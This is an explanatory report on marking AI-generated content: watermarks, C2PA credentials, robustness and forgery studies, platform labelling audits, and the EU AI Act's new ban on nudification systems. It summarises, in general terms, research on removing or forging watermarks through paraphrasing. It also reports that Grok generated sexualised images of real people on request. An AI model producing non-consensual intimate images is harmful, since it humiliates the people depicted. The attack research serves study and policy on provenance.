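The method tolerates some editing, because changing one word disturbs only the digits for that word and the next four. It is harder to say how well marks survive deliberate attempts to remove them, partly because that depends on who has access to the key. Marking and checking use the same secret key, so publishing it would help people forge or remove the mark. Providers therefore run the detector themselves or share it with people they trust. When Anthropic announced its watermark, it was still working out the details of a detection service.

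### Marks in pictures, sound and video

Developers usually add image watermarks after the model has finished the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes the system that Google uses for all its AI-generated images, which by then had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels, and another, the decoder, looks for those changes. DeepMind trains both to minimize detection errors while keeping the difference between the original and marked pictures below a set limit. It also crops, compresses or filters the pictures at random during training, so the networks learn a pattern that can withstand everyday handling.

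A stronger mark survives more of this handling but is easier to see. The developers tested visibility by trying to spot the marked picture in each pair, and wanted the mark to be subtle enough that they would do little better than guessing. They also asked outside raters to look for flaws in single pictures, since users rarely have the original to compare. Black-and-white photographs, logos with a few flat colours and pixel art were the hardest to mark invisibly because, like factual sentences, they leave little room for small changes.

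Gowal and colleagues chose to add the watermark after generation so that one decoder could check the output of every model Google makes, now and later. Building the watermark into the generation process, as text watermarks do, can avoid any loss of quality, but if each model had a different mark, a platform would have to run many detectors on every picture. Adding it afterwards also makes the system easy to share. OpenAI now uses SynthID for its images too, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

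Audio watermarks work the same way, by changing the sound in ways listeners cannot hear. In video, the encoder marks individual frames. Audio and video files are long enough for the software to mark one part while the model generates the next, but an image is marked only after it is finished, so the user has to wait. Google therefore tries to keep this delay to a few per cent of the generation time.

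### How a content credential works

Unlike a watermark, a content credential records how something was made without changing its pixels or words. The C2PA standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives the example of a picture from an invented image generator, Fabrikam Text2Image. The credential records that version 3.5 of the program created the picture on 15 March 2026 at 14:30 UTC. It also contains a standard code meaning that a trained AI model made the whole picture without using existing media as its main input. The company can add the model's name and type.

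The program that makes the file also makes the record, in four steps:

1. It writes a list of statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the list.
3. It gathers references to these statements into a single document, the claim, and signs it with a private key.
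4. It stores everything in the file's metadata or in a separate file alongside.

The company behind the program or camera usually signs the record. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines what produces the claim as hardware or software, never a person. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator therefore signs nothing, and the record need not mention them.

Anyone can check a credential, for instance by uploading the file to a free website. The checking software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then tests the signature with the signer's public key. Because that key can confirm signatures but not create them, the public can check credentials without being able to forge them, which is an advantage over secret-key watermarks.

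A correct signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the record, but not who that holder is. Content credentials identify the holder the way secure websites do, with a certificate from an authority that vouches for the key's owner. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between files with no credential, a valid credential and a trusted credential. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the file or its record. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. If a forger created a certificate in OpenAI's name and signed a picture with it, the credential would be valid but not trusted. Certificates also expire, so the signer can have an independent service date-stamp the record to show that the certificate was still good when the record was signed.

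An ordinary edit breaks the match between the file and its hash, so editing software that supports the standard signs a new record, which refers to the old one as an ingredient and lists the changes. A newspaper can then see that a photograph came from a camera, that someone cropped it and that an AI tool later extended the sky. The standard, now at version 2.4, covers most common image, video, audio and document formats. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, added live video and plain text.

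C2PA (2025) stresses that a credential does not certify that the content is true. If a camera photographed a forged image on a screen, it would still sign an accurate record of having taken a picture. Readers still have to judge whether the signer is honest and what the picture shows.

A missing credential gives almost no information about where a picture came from. The picture may come from an ordinary camera or an AI generator that does not support the standard, or from an AI generator that does, because a screenshot or file conversion can destroy the credential. By 14 May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's formal testing, although other companies use the standard without this testing.

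C2PA recommends two ways of finding a lost record. A watermark in the picture can point to a copy of the record in a database. The signer can also store a fingerprint, a number calculated from the look of the picture. Unlike the hash, a fingerprint stays much the same after small changes to the picture, so software can search a database for the closest match, much as a music app identifies a song from a short recording. The match is only probable, and both methods work only if somebody has kept the record.

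### Identifying the user

These marks don't have to identify the person who used the model. Anthropic states that its text watermark and key contain no information about a user, an organisation or a conversation. The signed notes that Claude attaches to image files record only Claude's involvement. Such a mark can show that a picture came from Google's generator, as with the forged photograph of Maduro, without revealing who typed the prompt.

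An image watermark can also carry a payload, a short message that the decoder reads. Gowal and colleagues note that the payload can distinguish between models or users. Eight bits are enough for 256 models, while a separate number for everyone on Earth would take 33 bits. Longer payloads are harder to hide and to recover from a damaged picture, so a provider that put a user number in every image would have to accept lower image quality or less reliable decoding.

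Credentials can name people much more easily, because a signed record has room for any text. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* defines an optional, separately signed addition to a C2PA record that links a file to a named person or organisation. A photographer might want this to claim credit for a picture, but it could endanger someone photographing a protest if it were on by default. C2PA also lets software record the user's prompt and reference images. The advertiser from the first section might not want competitors to find hers in the finished advertisement. The specification therefore strongly encourages companies to let users choose whether to include these details.

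A provider can use its logs to trace text that carries no watermark. If the logs also record accounts, the provider can identify the account holder, which a watermark alone does not allow. Logs also cover short passages and passages whose wording is fixed, which are hard to watermark because the model has little choice of words.

Aaronson considered this option in 2022 and thought it might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but had two objections to using it routinely. One is privacy. If the public could search the log, anyone could submit a guess at what the model had produced for other people, and a match would show that some user had received that answer. Storing fingerprints instead of full copies would limit what a thief could read in the log but would not stop such guessing.

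Aaronson's other objection is that a match in the log may not show that the text came from the model. Any competent model asked for the first hundred prime numbers gives the same list, and so does a person with a textbook, so both would match the log. Extra length doesn't help, since a list of a thousand primes is just as predictable.

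## Do the marks survive, and what does a missing mark show?

A provenance control can fail in four ways: someone removes or damages the mark, on purpose or by accident; someone forges it; the model that made the content never added one; or nobody checks for it. Forgery makes a found mark less trustworthy, while the other failures make AI content look unmarked.

### How much editing a text mark survives

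Light editing does little to weaken the marks. *ByteMark* (2026) tested marked passages with 15% of their words deleted at random, or with the same proportion of random tokens inserted. A passage with Google's SynthID mark still got a higher detection score than a human-written one more than 99% of the time.

Heavier editing weakens the signal faster than one might expect. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a formula for an editor who replaces words at random. In SynthID-Text each digit depends on the word and the four before it, so if the editor replaces a share d of the words, the share of places that keep their signal is

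(1 − d)⁵

Replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing 20% leaves 33%. In the one-layer example from the previous section, a marked text of 200 words had 30 more ones than chance would give, and a z-score of 4.24. With 10% of the words replaced, the surplus falls to about 18 and the z-score to 2.5, which human text would reach about once in 160 times. With 20% replaced, the z-score is 1.4, which human text would reach about once in 12 times. The detector would need roughly 1,860 words edited at that rate to reach the same z-score as 200 unedited words. The real system has 30 layers and does better than this example.

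The European Union's voluntary code of practice for meeting its marking rules requires companies that sign it to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. In simulations by Delbianco and colleagues, texts of about that length could be too short, after ordinary editing, for a firm verdict on whether they were watermarked.

Paraphrasing does far more damage because it changes most of the words at once. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) had one of Google's open models answer five prompts with SynthID-Text switched on. The detector found the mark in four of the answers. They then had another company's model write a paraphrase and a summary of each answer, and the detector found the mark in none of these ten texts. The test was very small, and even the best original scored only 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52.

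Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, ran a larger test of three text watermarks, with 30 marked texts for each. Their SynthID detector recognised only six of its 30 unedited texts and rated the rest uncertain. When the recognised texts were paraphrased, 58 of the 59 paraphrases lost the mark. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), an error rate far too high to justify accusing anyone. They concluded that none of the three watermarks, as tested, would meet the standards that US federal courts apply to scientific evidence.

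The poor result on unedited text probably comes from using an open-source version of SynthID rather than Google's own. Tamim and Khan cite a larger benchmark, WaterPark, in which SynthID's detection rate was 99.8% on clean text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single pass through ChatGPT brought all ten methods in the benchmark below 30%. The tests for *VOW* (2026), which used a much newer model to paraphrase, also found no scheme that stayed reliably detectable. The exact rates vary with the set-up, but all of these tests show a large loss.

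### Pictures, video and file records

Image watermarks survive everyday handling better than metadata does. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded what they could. The platforms had removed most of the original content credentials and other metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' marks.

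A mark is less likely to survive an AI edit that changes what a picture shows. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a mark trained to withstand edits that keep the main content. When another model replaced the main subject, the scene or the action, the detector flagged about 22–23% of the marked pictures, but also 17–22% of unmarked pictures edited in the same way, which is barely better than chance. The experiment shows what can happen to a good research watermark, but it did not include Google's SynthID.

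*VideoMarkBench* (2025) tested four watermarks on videos from three generators under 12 kinds of alteration, and found that none held up against a wide range of them. According to a summary in *RobustSora* (2025), ordinary compression could weaken detection at moderate quality settings. All four watermarks failed completely against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked. Keeping the detector secret therefore gives the marks some protection, but makes it harder to let the public check them.

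### The impossibility theorem

These tests cover particular watermarks, so a better one might still be possible. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that there are limits to how much better it could be. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. The theorem assumes that the watermark wrongly flags unmarked content with a probability of at most ε, and that the attacker has three advantages:

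- The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that keep the quality with at least some fixed probability p.
- Such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough of them, say t, the result no longer depends on the starting point.

Under these conditions an attacker has about a (1 − ε)/2 chance of removing the mark without loss of quality, in a number of attempts proportional to t/p. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of unmarked content (ε = 0.1), the chance is about 45%. The chance is halved because the theorem requires the conditions to hold only for answers of at least median quality. If they hold for almost all answers, it approaches 1 − ε. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the provider uses.

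The provider chooses the key independently of the attacker's changes. Once the changed answer no longer depends on the original, it is also independent of the key, so the detector flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text.

The theorem sets no limit on t, so it would hold even if the attack took a million years. It also guarantees the attacker an equally good answer, but not necessarily the same one. That is enough for a student who wants an essay that would get the same grade, but not for someone who needs to keep a particular picture or argument. The theorem does not cover weak watermarks, which only have to survive a stated set of changes, such as small edits.

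Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, and removed all five with a slight loss of quality. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) replied in *Sandcastles in the Storm* that the assumptions fail in practice. In 4,555 tests, AI models always identified which of two original texts an altered one had come from, even after hundreds of changes, so the altered texts had not become independent of the originals. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a standard measure of accuracy. Attacks removed the mark 26% of the time, or about 10% once human reviewers had excluded the texts that had got worse.

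That 10% is far from the near-total losses in the paraphrasing tests, but the experiments measured different things. Harel-Canada and colleagues chose two of their three watermarks for their resistance to paraphrasing, left out SynthID, and had people check the results. They also used models from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that better models would help attackers more than defenders, since a better model also judges quality better. The reply shows that removing some watermarks was difficult in 2025, but it does not refute the theorem.

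*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the theorem does not apply to program code, because there is no efficient way, in general, to check that an altered program still does exactly what the user asked. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves that certain image watermarks survive limited attacks, in which the attacker has only restricted use of the detector. *CLUE-MARK* (2024), however, proves that no watermark can be perfectly robust while also being accurate and undetectable without the key. Buyers can reasonably ask which changes a watermark survives, but should not expect it to survive all of them.

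### Forged marks

A forger instead puts a genuine-looking mark on content that the provider's model did not make. Gowal and colleagues, who developed SynthID for images, list this among the threats they considered, since a forged mark could falsely attribute an incriminating picture to a company. It could also discredit a real photograph. If someone added an AI watermark to a genuine picture of a police beating, the detector's result would support the officers' claim that the picture is fake.

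*Reject and Report* (2026) notes that some image watermarks can be forged from a single marked picture. The provider may not notice, because a detector that only accepts or rejects a mark does not reveal an attack. The paper therefore proposes a watermark that exposes forgery attempts, so that its owner can investigate and change the key.

Content credentials depend on the signer's security. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 after a security flaw and had to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable*. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the C2PA standard also lets software leave certain parts of a file outside the hash, so someone can alter those parts without breaking the credential. It adds that promotional material has sometimes overstated what the standard can do.

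### Models that never marked anything

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examines 200 pictures collected from X that were made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID mark in only 36 of them (18%), mainly because most of the pictures dated from before OpenAI finished introducing the mark. The tool flagged none of the non-AI pictures tested.

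Old output will stay unmarked however good new watermarks become. Some models still in use also produce unmarked output. For example, United Nations University noted that Anthropic's text marking did not yet cover older Claude models. The EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the mark out.

### Who checks

Most people never run a detector, so they depend on social media platforms to find the marks and show a label. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms for its March 2026 audit. Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated the audit in September with files from more tools but far fewer uploads.

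| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram's jump is too large to be chance, but its exact size is unclear because the two audits used different files. Across all four platforms in September, 36 of 59 uploads (61%) got a label, although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. Platforms also missed signals that others caught. For example, TikTok left both OpenAI files unlabelled, while Instagram and X labelled them.

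Labelling was worse for posts from real users. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the platforms for sensitive topics such as war and elections and examined 400 of the posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning fakes that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of these (33%) had a label. The numbers are small, and the researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes.

Labelling errors also affect human work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 platforms say they label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal a wrong label.

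Public access to detectors is patchy. Anyone can use OpenAI's tool, but it handles only still images and audio, according to EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union. Anthropic lets only selected organisations use its text detector. In August 2026 Indicator looked for public detectors from 13 companies and found none for seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

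The EU's code should widen access to detectors. According to the law firms Freshfields and Slaughter and May, signatories must offer a detector that is free in principle, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge if it is expensive to run. Companies may limit text detectors to verified experts while the results are too unreliable for general use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detection work together, so that a newsroom doesn't have to try each company's tool separately.

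### What a missing mark shows

Suppose a news desk receives 1,000 pictures, half from cameras and half from AI generators. Its detector finds every surviving mark and never flags a camera picture. If half of the AI pictures carry a mark, the detector finds 250 of them. Of the 750 pictures left, 250 are AI, so an unmarked picture has a one in three chance of being AI. If 95% carry a mark, the detector finds 475. Only 25 of the remaining 525 are AI, so the chance falls to 4.8%.

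In general, if a share b of all the pictures are AI and a share m of those have a detectable mark, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)]

The answer depends heavily on how common AI pictures are to begin with:

| AI share of all pictures | 50% of AI pictures marked | 80% marked | 95% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |
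| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

People who want to deceive have more reason than others to use an unmarked model or remove the mark, but the 95% column treats all AI pictures alike. Suppose 40 of the 500 AI pictures are deliberate forgeries and half of those are unmarked, while nearly all the harmless ones are marked, so that 95% of the AI pictures still carry a mark. Before the check, 40 of the 1,000 pictures were forgeries, or 4%. Afterwards, 20 of the 525 unmarked pictures are forgeries, or 3.8%. The check has removed hundreds of harmless AI pictures, but the chance that a remaining picture is a forgery has barely changed.

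A detected mark is much stronger evidence than a missing one. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one camera picture in 1,000, it would average half a false alarm for every 250 correct results. Unless someone forged the mark, a particular provider's model very probably helped make the picture. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors report a mark as "supported," "not supported" or "inconclusive", and stress that a negative result does not establish human authorship.

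A missing label is even weaker evidence. If platforms labelled only 33% of the AI pictures in the half-and-half example, an unlabelled picture would still have a 40% chance of being AI, down from 50% before checking for a label. Yet Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labelling some AI content can make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

### Marking real pictures instead

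One response is to sign genuine photographs rather than try to identify fakes. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued for "fingerprinting real media". In October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and by late 2025 most major manufacturers supported the C2PA standard. This approach has better incentives because photojournalists want to keep the mark on their pictures, while forgers want to remove it from theirs. It also doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate.

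But the same calculation applies to a missing signature. If only 5% of the 500 camera pictures on the news desk are signed, an unsigned picture has a 49% chance of being real, barely below the 50% it started with. If 95% are signed, the chance falls to 4.8%, and editors would have reason to distrust almost everything unsigned, including pictures from a witness with an old phone and pictures that lost their signatures in an editing program that does not support the standard. Signing works best where a newsroom can require it of its own photographers, and worst for unexpected events filmed by strangers.

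### Are marks for ordinary users enough?

Critics doubt that imperfect marks are worth writing into law. Nemecek and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", because a company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, but a robust one costs money and may drive users to competitors that don't mark their output. They argue that without common standards and outside testing, regulators cannot tell whether a watermark works.

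Defenders reply that marks need only work on people who make little effort to avoid them. Ian Weber, for example, removed only the visible mark from the Maduro picture, so SynthID could still reveal that it was AI-generated. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this argument, and think weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation less convenient and help developers keep AI output out of their training data.

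When no one is trying to remove a watermark, it is more likely to survive in a picture than in text. Someone who posts an AI picture without thinking about watermarks will usually leave SynthID in place. A student who asks a second chatbot to make an essay sound more natural may remove the text mark without knowing it was there. A teacher or employer who relies on text marks will therefore mostly catch people who copied the answer unchanged.

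## Which harms can a label prevent, and which have led to bans?

A label tells people that an AI system made something, so even a label that nobody could remove could prevent only harms that depend on people not knowing this. A label could help with the forged photograph of Maduro in custody, but would do little about the AI-generated nude of a colleague.

### The deception test

A label can help prevent a harm only if the harm depends on a false belief that the label corrects. It can therefore fail even against harms caused entirely by deception, such as phishing. A phishing email misleads the reader about who sent it, not whether AI wrote it. Real banks also write emails with AI, so an "AI-generated" label would not help a customer recognise a fraud. The bank's digital signature on its genuine messages would help more.

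| Output | False belief the harm depends on | What a label can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forged press photograph | That a camera recorded the scene | Correct the belief, if viewers see the label |
| Cloned voice in a phone scam | That a relative is speaking | Correct the belief, if the warning arrives during the call |
| Phishing email | That the bank sent it | Very little |
| Intimate image of a real person | None | Show that she did not pose for it, but not undo the humiliation |
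| Sexual abuse material showing a child | None | Help police work out whether there is a real child to rescue |
| Malicious code | None | Perhaps help to trace the attacker |
| Toxin design | None | Almost nothing |

Victims' accounts support the entry for intimate images. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI deepfake boom is outpacing Europe's safeguards* describes Laura, a British sex worker who found a picture online of herself kissing somebody famous, a kiss that had never happened. Laura was used to publishing sexual pictures of herself, but this one made her feel sick because she had lost control over her image. A contribution published by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, notes that such images are no less traumatic because they are fake. These accounts show that the harm can occur without deception, but they don't show how often it does.

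A label would still help such a victim somewhat. Some people who see the picture, perhaps including an employer or a relative, will believe it is real, and proof that it is fake protects her from that part of the harm.

A mark could also limit how widely the picture spreads, since a platform that detected both nudity and an AI mark could hold the upload for review. But the mark would not show whether the person agreed, because a consenting performer's picture would carry the same one. The platform would also depend on the generator to add the mark. The large companies that do so mostly refuse to make these pictures anyway, while people who sell undressing services have good reason to leave it out.

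Traceability might deter people from making such pictures at all, but in the Grok episode a visible origin alone clearly did not. Grok posted the pictures on X from its own account, in reply to the users who requested them, so anyone could see that a machine had made them and which accounts had asked. No watermark could have made the origin plainer, yet users requested enormous numbers of these pictures. Many X accounts do not show their owner's real name, and few users can have expected punishment. Prosecuting people whom a provider's records identify might deter others.

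### Code, toxins and the suppliers of materials

The harm from malicious code doesn't depend on a false belief either, since an exploit works on the target machine whether or not its author used AI. A watermark or the provider's logs might help investigators trace the attacker, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model at home.

In 2021 the drug discovery model MegaSyn proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, and labelling them as AI designs would not have made any of them less poisonous. But a poisoner still needs ingredients and equipment, as Anderljung and Hazell emphasise, and usually has to buy them, so those sales are another place to act besides the model and its output. The MegaSyn researchers warned in 2022 that hundreds of companies around the world make chemicals to order, with few checks to stop them from making a new toxic agent.

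Chemical suppliers are well placed to screen orders. A supplier sees a name, a delivery address, a quantity and a payment, and can ask for a licence, while a model provider sees only a question. Refusing an order also stops someone who took the recipe from an open-weight model or a textbook, which filters on a model provider's servers cannot do. But official lists name known chemicals, and a model like MegaSyn proposes new ones, so suppliers would have to judge whether an unfamiliar molecule is likely to be toxic, perhaps with similar software.

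Someone making an intimate image needs no such supplier, only a portrait, and most people have one online. Once the model has produced the picture, the maker only has to show it to somebody to cause harm. The generator is therefore the main place to prevent the harm, which helps to explain why intimate images have led to a ban sooner than code or toxins.

### Grok and the case against the capability itself

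EU law had previously dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who steered the new rules through, said people saw a gap in the law. MEPs initiated the ban, and nudification apps had been causing scandals for years. But Grok probably drew the biggest wave of public attention, rather than the small, dubious websites, according to Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026).

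The deepfakes that followed the launch of Grok's picture-editing feature tested existing EU laws, as Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Authorities soon opened investigations into X. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, argued that existing law already allowed authorities to order X to change or switch off the feature.

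AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blamed users for their prompts. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues instead that offering the capability was itself a wrong. Social media rules are written for platforms that provide the tools while users provide the content, so the platform responds to an illegal post by removing it and perhaps closing the account. Once Grok was part of X, however, the platform's own system was making the pictures, and a trivial request was enough to get one. Removing pictures, labelling them and punishing users all come after the harm, and the work grows with every new picture as long as the system can still make them.

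Just Security argues that responsibility can extend beyond the user who asks for a fake nude, even though someone with an ordinary photo editor could always have made one. Its argument draws on areas of law such as product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for designs that predictably cause injury. The events of January support this argument, because revealing images made up a far smaller share of Grok's output after the company restricted the feature, although the users were probably much the same people.

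X also blocked certain prompts only in some countries, which Just Security considers plainly inadequate. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. More importantly, someone outside Britain can make a picture of a British woman, and it can circulate in Britain within minutes. On this argument, X should have applied the block worldwide.

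Just Security suggests that regulators might extend the same reasoning to models that write malware, impersonate people, mass-produce targeted disinformation or explain how to make dangerous substances. Under that reasoning, dual use is a poor defence if the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. The reasoning fits some of these harms better than others. Regulators could move quickly against Grok because the harm from these images was not in dispute, and honest users lose almost nothing when a model refuses to undress strangers. But if a model refuses to write exploits, people who repair software lose access to them too.

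### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices the Act prohibits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, added two more prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives their wording.

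Article 5(1)(ba) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular use. Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent, and the child need not be identifiable or real. Koever notes that the exceptions are very narrow and mainly serve bodies such as the police.

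Neither ban depends on anyone being deceived, whereas the Act defines a deepfake as content that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". For intimate images, the recitals, which are the regulation's explanatory notes, require only that the person's face, voice or body look or sound credible, so the setting can be absurd. The ban would cover a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon, even with a caption saying that AI made it, but not a cartoon of the same politician, though that might also be cruel.

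Almost any capable image generator could produce a nude of a real person if its provider took no precautions, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover nearly all of them. Paragraph 1a therefore limits both bans to providers whose system meets one of two conditions:

- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

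A website that sells digital undressing of people in photos meets the purpose condition. To operate lawfully, it would need a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person pictured, who is usually not the person uploading the photo.

The other condition is aimed at general products. Grok, as it worked in the first days of January 2026, would very probably have met it, because the outcome was foreseeable, anyone could reproduce it with a short prompt, and the barriers came later. OpenAI's image generator is a harder case. Attempts to misuse it are foreseeable, and a few forbidden images got through in the company's own test. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing them, but the regulation sets no percentage. Koever notes that people can also get round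 the blocks at OpenAI and Google, so regulators will have to decide how much circumvention to tolerate.

The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. Almost all of them are capability restrictions. Marking the output is not among them, presumably because a marked image still shows the person nude. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that being transparent about such content "is not nearly enough".

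The Act's exemption for much free and open-source software does not cover these bans. Organisations such as AlgorithmWatch warned that making developers of open models liable for every misuse by others would stifle research and favour large companies. According to Koever, the rules take account of this by treating someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, as the provider of a new system with their own liability. It is less clear where the original developer's responsibility ends. Removing a filter can be as easy as it was with early versions of Stable Diffusion, and regulators may not regard that as a significant technical change. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

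The ban on using such systems is narrower than the ban on supplying them. It covers only a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph at home would therefore not breach the ban on use, although the website he used might breach the ban on supply. Any case against him would have to rely on other laws.

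The ban on intimate images does not cover several lawful uses. Virtual fitting rooms may show people in clothes they have not bought, as long as no intimate parts are visible, and doctors may use AI to simulate anatomy with the patient's consent. Someone may also brighten an existing intimate photograph or change its background, because neither edit makes the picture more revealing.

The Act contains no comparable ban on systems that write malicious code or design toxins. Article 55 instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit any specific output. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and publishing the weights does not exempt it.

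### The marking duty that arrived on the same day

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December, the day the bans took effect. A company that offers an image generator in the EU must now mark the generator's ordinary pictures and take adequate steps to keep the generator from undressing people without their consent.

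The law is more lenient about marks than about intimate images. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the cost and the type of content. Tools that assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, need not mark anything, so most proofreading is exempt. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the marking rules, compared with €35 million or 7% for breaking the bans.

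Marks that only software can read do not warn a person scrolling through a feed. A separate rule in Article 50 requires deployers who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial by the time someone first sees it. Ian Weber, the hobbyist who posted the Maduro picture, would probably not count as a deployer. If he made the same picture today, the law would require Google to mark it but would not require him to label it, so viewers would still depend on X to find the mark and display a warning.

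The Act does not specify which marks to use. The Code of Practice on marking and labelling fills in the details for companies that sign it, including the rules described above on watermarking longer texts and offering detectors. The code is voluntary but has some legal weight, because the amended Article 50(7) requires the Commission to assess whether following a code is adequate to meet the marking and labelling duties. If it finds a code inadequate, it may impose common rules instead. Companies that do not sign still have to mark their output and will need to show in some other way that their method is good enough.

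California and China also require marks, but they assign different duties to providers and platforms. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to August 2026, applies to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio (but not text), let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. From 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data and show it to users. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text too, and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata. Chinese platforms already have to check uploads for the hidden label, and must flag content as suspected AI if they find traces of generation without one. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must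 then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. The EU's marking duty covers text and has no minimum number of users, but unlike the Chinese rules, it does not itself require platforms to look for the marks.

### The first evidence on enforcement

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, published by Indicator. Green MEPs, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The MEPs had an interest in the result, but anyone with a browser could check whether a site was online.

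The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of the more than 38 million worldwide. A year earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten of the top sites had received just over 10 million visits. The two lists may contain different sites, so the growth is uncertain, but nothing suggests that demand was falling before the ban.

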